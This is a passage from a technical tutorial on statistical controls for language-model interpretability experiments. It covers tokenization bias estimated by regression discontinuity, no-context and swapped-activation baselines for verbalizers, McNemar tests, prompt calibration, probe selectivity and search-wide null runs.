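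Using bytes removes learned tokens, but different characters can still share pieces, as when Chinese characters start with the same bytes. When native speakers altered the questions with typing errors, missing accents and similar changes, the byte-level model lost 22% of its accuracy on average, the same as three models with ordinary tokenizers. It did better on English spelling mistakes, losing 4% compared with an average of 11%.

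### The effect of having a token

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, asked how much the probability a model assigns to a string depends on whether the string has its own token. Comparing strings inside and outside the vocabulary won't answer this, because the vocabulary is built from frequent strings, which models predict better anyway. Splitting a word that normally has its own token won't either, because the model has only been trained on the unsplit version.

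"Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias" uses the order in which byte-pair encoding adds tokens to measure the effect of including a token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary size such as 32,000 is an arbitrary choice, and running the algorithm past it produces the tokens that would have come next. The tokens ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first is in the vocabulary. Economists call a comparison across an arbitrary cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

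For a string $v$ with rank $r_v$ and a cutoff at $K$, the researchers fit

$$Y(v) = f(r_v) + \psi\,\mathbf{1}[r_v \le K],$$

where $Y(v)$ is the average log-probability of the string and $f$ is a smooth trend, here a straight line. The second term adds $\psi$ only for strings inside the vocabulary, so $\psi$ is the size of the jump at the cutoff.

As an invented example, suppose $Y$ averages −7.5 for strings 1,000 places before the cutoff and −10.8 for strings 1,000 places after it. The difference is 3.3, but some of it comes from the trend. If $Y$ falls by 0.2 for every 1,000 places on both sides, extending the two trends to the cutoff gives −7.7 and −10.6, so the jump is 2.9.

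The real jump was close to this. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had a log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for the same strings without their own tokens. The difference of 2.88 makes a string nearly 18 times as probable ($e^{2.88} \approx 17.8$). In models with 340 and 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect persisted through training. After a sharp drop in the first 2,000 steps, it slowly grew in the small model.

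The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, which is plausible because the developers fix the vocabulary size in advance. The estimates were unstable with fewer than about 500 strings in the window and became stable with at least 1,000 on each side. They apply to strings near the cutoff. The models were small and trained on English.

This result suggests that interpretability experiments should not compare the probability of a one-token word with that of a split word, in a lens readout or elsewhere. The same design could measure the confound directly if $Y$ were a probe's score or a feature's activation. However, it requires the order of merges beyond the cutoff, which developers rarely publish, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models.

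### One hundred letters

Suppose a researcher testing for question priming has 100 letters from travellers and saves one activation from each. A verbalizer receives each activation with a question that mentions a landmark, like the earlier one about a city known for its iron tower. It names the right city for 78 letters.

The researcher then removes the evidence by asking the same questions without the activations, and the verbalizer is right for 61. This is the no-context baseline. Most of the 78 correct answers were therefore available from the questions alone. The activations may still have helped, and to find out, the researcher compares the two answers for each letter:

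| | Right without activation | Wrong without activation |
|---|---|---|
| Right with activation | 57 | 21 |
| Wrong with activation | 4 | 18 |

The 57 letters that were right both times and the 18 that were wrong both times say nothing about the difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 25. If the activations made no difference, these should split about evenly, but 21 changed for the better and 4 for the worse:

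$$\chi^2 = \frac{(21-4)^2}{21+4} = \frac{289}{25} = 11.56.$$

With so few changes, an exact calculation is safer. The chance that 25 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 21 to 4 is 0.0009. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 100 would give a weaker result, about 0.009, because it ignores that both runs use the same letters.

The gain is 17 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 26, so the activations almost certainly helped, but far less than you would infer from the 78 alone.

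An empty input may be unlike anything the verbalizer received in training, so it could lower the baseline for reasons unrelated to the letter. Using an activation from a different letter avoids this problem. Suppose the researcher asks about the iron tower but supplies an activation from a letter written in Rome, and does the same kind of swap for every letter. The verbalizer names the landmark's city 55 times and the other letter's city 12 times. The question can't explain those 12 answers, because the verbalizer named the other letter's city only once when it had no activation.

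The swapped run also has a weakness, because the wrong activation can mislead the verbalizer as well as fail to help it. This makes the gap between 78 and 55 larger than the gain of 17. The two baselines measure different things, so both are worth reporting.

### Two questions, with and without the evidence

The researcher can also ask a more neutral question, "Where is the writer?" The verbalizer now gets 34 right with the activations. Without them, every input is identical, so it always answers "Paris", which is right for 6 letters. Together, the four runs form a two-by-two design:

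| Question | With activation | Without activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a landmark | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| Neutral | 34 | 6 | 28 |

If $m_{qe}$ is the number of correct answers, with $q = 1$ for the landmark question and $e = 1$ when the activation is present, the interaction is

$$I = (m_{11} - m_{10}) - (m_{01} - m_{00}) = 17 - 28 = -11.$$

A negative interaction means that the question and the activation partly supply the same information. When the landmark already identifies the city, the activation has less to add. An interaction near zero would suggest that the question adds correct answers whether or not the evidence is there. A positive interaction would suggest that the question helps the verbalizer extract information from the activation. One would want a positive interaction in the Jacobian-lens experiment in which "adjective" appeared only after a question about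 parts of speech. The question and a passage that calls for an adjective should together make the label appear more often than their separate effects predict.

The interaction can depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or odds ratios. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 5% to 15% are both 10 points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.5 and the second by 3.4. In the letters example, the activation has a larger effect with the neutral question on both scales. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 8.1 with the neutral question and by 2.3 with the landmark question. It is best to choose the scale before looking at the results.

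The verbalizer might answer a neutral question with "in a hotel", which is true but counts as wrong. Worked examples in a prompt also prime the answer, even if the question is neutral. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model four solved examples before each LAMA question. The model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct only 24.7% of the time.

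### Subtracting the prompt's effect

Counting correct answers ignores changes in probability that don't alter the top answer. A finer measure compares the log-probability of an answer $y$ to question $q$ with and without evidence $e$:

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid q, e) - \log p(y \mid q).$$

This prompt-corrected score is 0 if the evidence makes no difference and positive if it makes the answer more likely. If the answer has several tokens, each term is the sum over those tokens.

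The score comes from two papers on how models choose answers. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noted that a model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. A model asked what someone should use to submerge himself in water may favour "bathtub" even when the listed option is "whirlpool bath". They therefore divided each option's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short generic prompt. For "The bar closed because", the generic prompt was "because". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of how stories continue.

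A test of priming must keep the entire question in the second term. If a researcher kept only the question's last word, as Holtzman and colleagues did, the subtraction would leave most of the question's effect in the score.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the prompt's effect by putting in text with no content. After two example film reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 rated the "review" N/A as positive with a probability of 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by this baseline:

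$$\hat q_i \propto \frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{N/A}}}.$$

If the model rates a real review 60% positive, the corrected scores are $0.60/0.618 = 0.97$ for positive and $0.40/0.382 = 1.05$ for negative. These normalize to about 48% and 52%, so the answer changes to negative. Taking logarithms turns the division into the same subtraction as in $s$. For LAMA, "Calibrate Before Use" used prompts such as "N/A was born in".

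Text meant to be empty can still affect a model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model leaned towards yes, probably because the two matched. The correction then adjusted for a bias that was not present with real examples.

Rare answers cause a different problem, as three invented scores show:

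| Answer | Question | With activation | Without activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Landmark | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Paris | Neutral | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Vaduz | Neutral | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 5.30 |

The scores in the first two rows are as expected, since the activation adds little once the question has mentioned an iron tower. But Vaduz, the capital of Liechtenstein, gets the highest score, and the verbalizer would almost never say it. If its baseline were two in a million instead of one, the score would drop by 0.69, and models' estimates of such small probabilities are unreliable. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probabilities of rare answers with no prompt at all "vary wildly", so they used a generic prompt. A researcher should report the raw probabilities next to the score and set in advance a minimum probability for an answer to count.

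### Random labels

Probes need a further control because they are trained. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang used their random word labels as a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" compared two probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Each probe was also trained on a control task, in which every word was assigned a random label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two were about equally accurate on the real task, but the control showed that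 the network could have memorized almost any labelling. To test for tokenizer artifacts, a researcher can assign the random labels to tokens instead of words.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe memorized. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can also solve the control task. High selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe. A layer whose activations no longer identify the current word will make any probe look selective. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in their November 2026 survey.

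### A null that searches as widely

A null is a run in which the effect can't be real, and it shows how often the method succeeds by accident. It must repeat every choice made in the original search. Suppose a researcher reads 32 layers at 10 token positions and counts a success if the right word appears anywhere. Accidental successes add up, as they did over the 32 attempts in Patchscopes. If each of the 320 readouts independently had a 1% chance of accidental success, the chance of at least one would be about 96%. A null that checked only the layer and position of the original success would give 1% and make the finding look secure. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the true figure would be below 96%, but repeating the whole search accounts for that.

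The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for it. The paper recommends running the whole method on $B$ null versions and computing

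$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null runs that do at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

For the neutral question about the letters, suppose the 34 correct answers came from the best of 32 layers. The researcher shuffles which city goes with which letter, scores all 32 layers again, and records the best score. If none of 99 shuffles reaches 34, then $p = 1/100 = 0.01$. The earlier McNemar result assumed the layer was chosen in advance. If the 78 came from the best of 32 layers, multiplying 0.0009 by 32 corrects for that choice and gives about 0.03. Choosing the layer on half of the letters and testing it on the other half would avoid the need for this correction.

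The choice of null limits what a test can show. Beating a model with random weights shows that training mattered, but a detector for the word "wait" can pass that test. Beating shuffled labels rules out lucky matches and some default answers as explanations, but it doesn't rule out genuine associations between tokens and labels.

### What order to run them in, and what to report

It makes sense to begin with the tests that are cheap and could end the inquiry:

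1. Before looking at results, write down the claim, the measure and the range of layers, positions and prompts to search. Set some items aside.
2. Ask the question without the evidence, and predict the result from the tokens alone. If either does as well as the full method, the experiment doesn't yet support a claim about the model's internals.
3. Repeat the full search on a null, and add a control task if there is a probe.
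4. Match or cross the items, swap the evidence between them, and add the neutral question. If the original text is available to a reader, include the text-only baseline. If single words might explain the result, insert them into unrelated text.
5. Split the words differently, with a check for general damage.
6. Repeat the experiment on models with other tokenizers. A regression discontinuity study is worth the expense mainly when the effect of tokenization is itself the question.

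The report should give the counts in every cell of a paired or two-by-two table, since percentages alone don't show how many items changed. It should list the layers, prompts and injection strengths that the researcher tried, including the ones that failed, and say how many items the matching removed. It should also show how the tokenizer splits the items and name the explanations that remain untested.

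For the 100 letters, the results would support the claim that the activations add correct answers for about 17 letters with the landmark question and 28 with the neutral one. The researcher would still need to run the text-only baseline and test letters that never name the city before knowing whether the verbalizer reads the city from something the target computed or recovers the word "Paris" from the letter's text.
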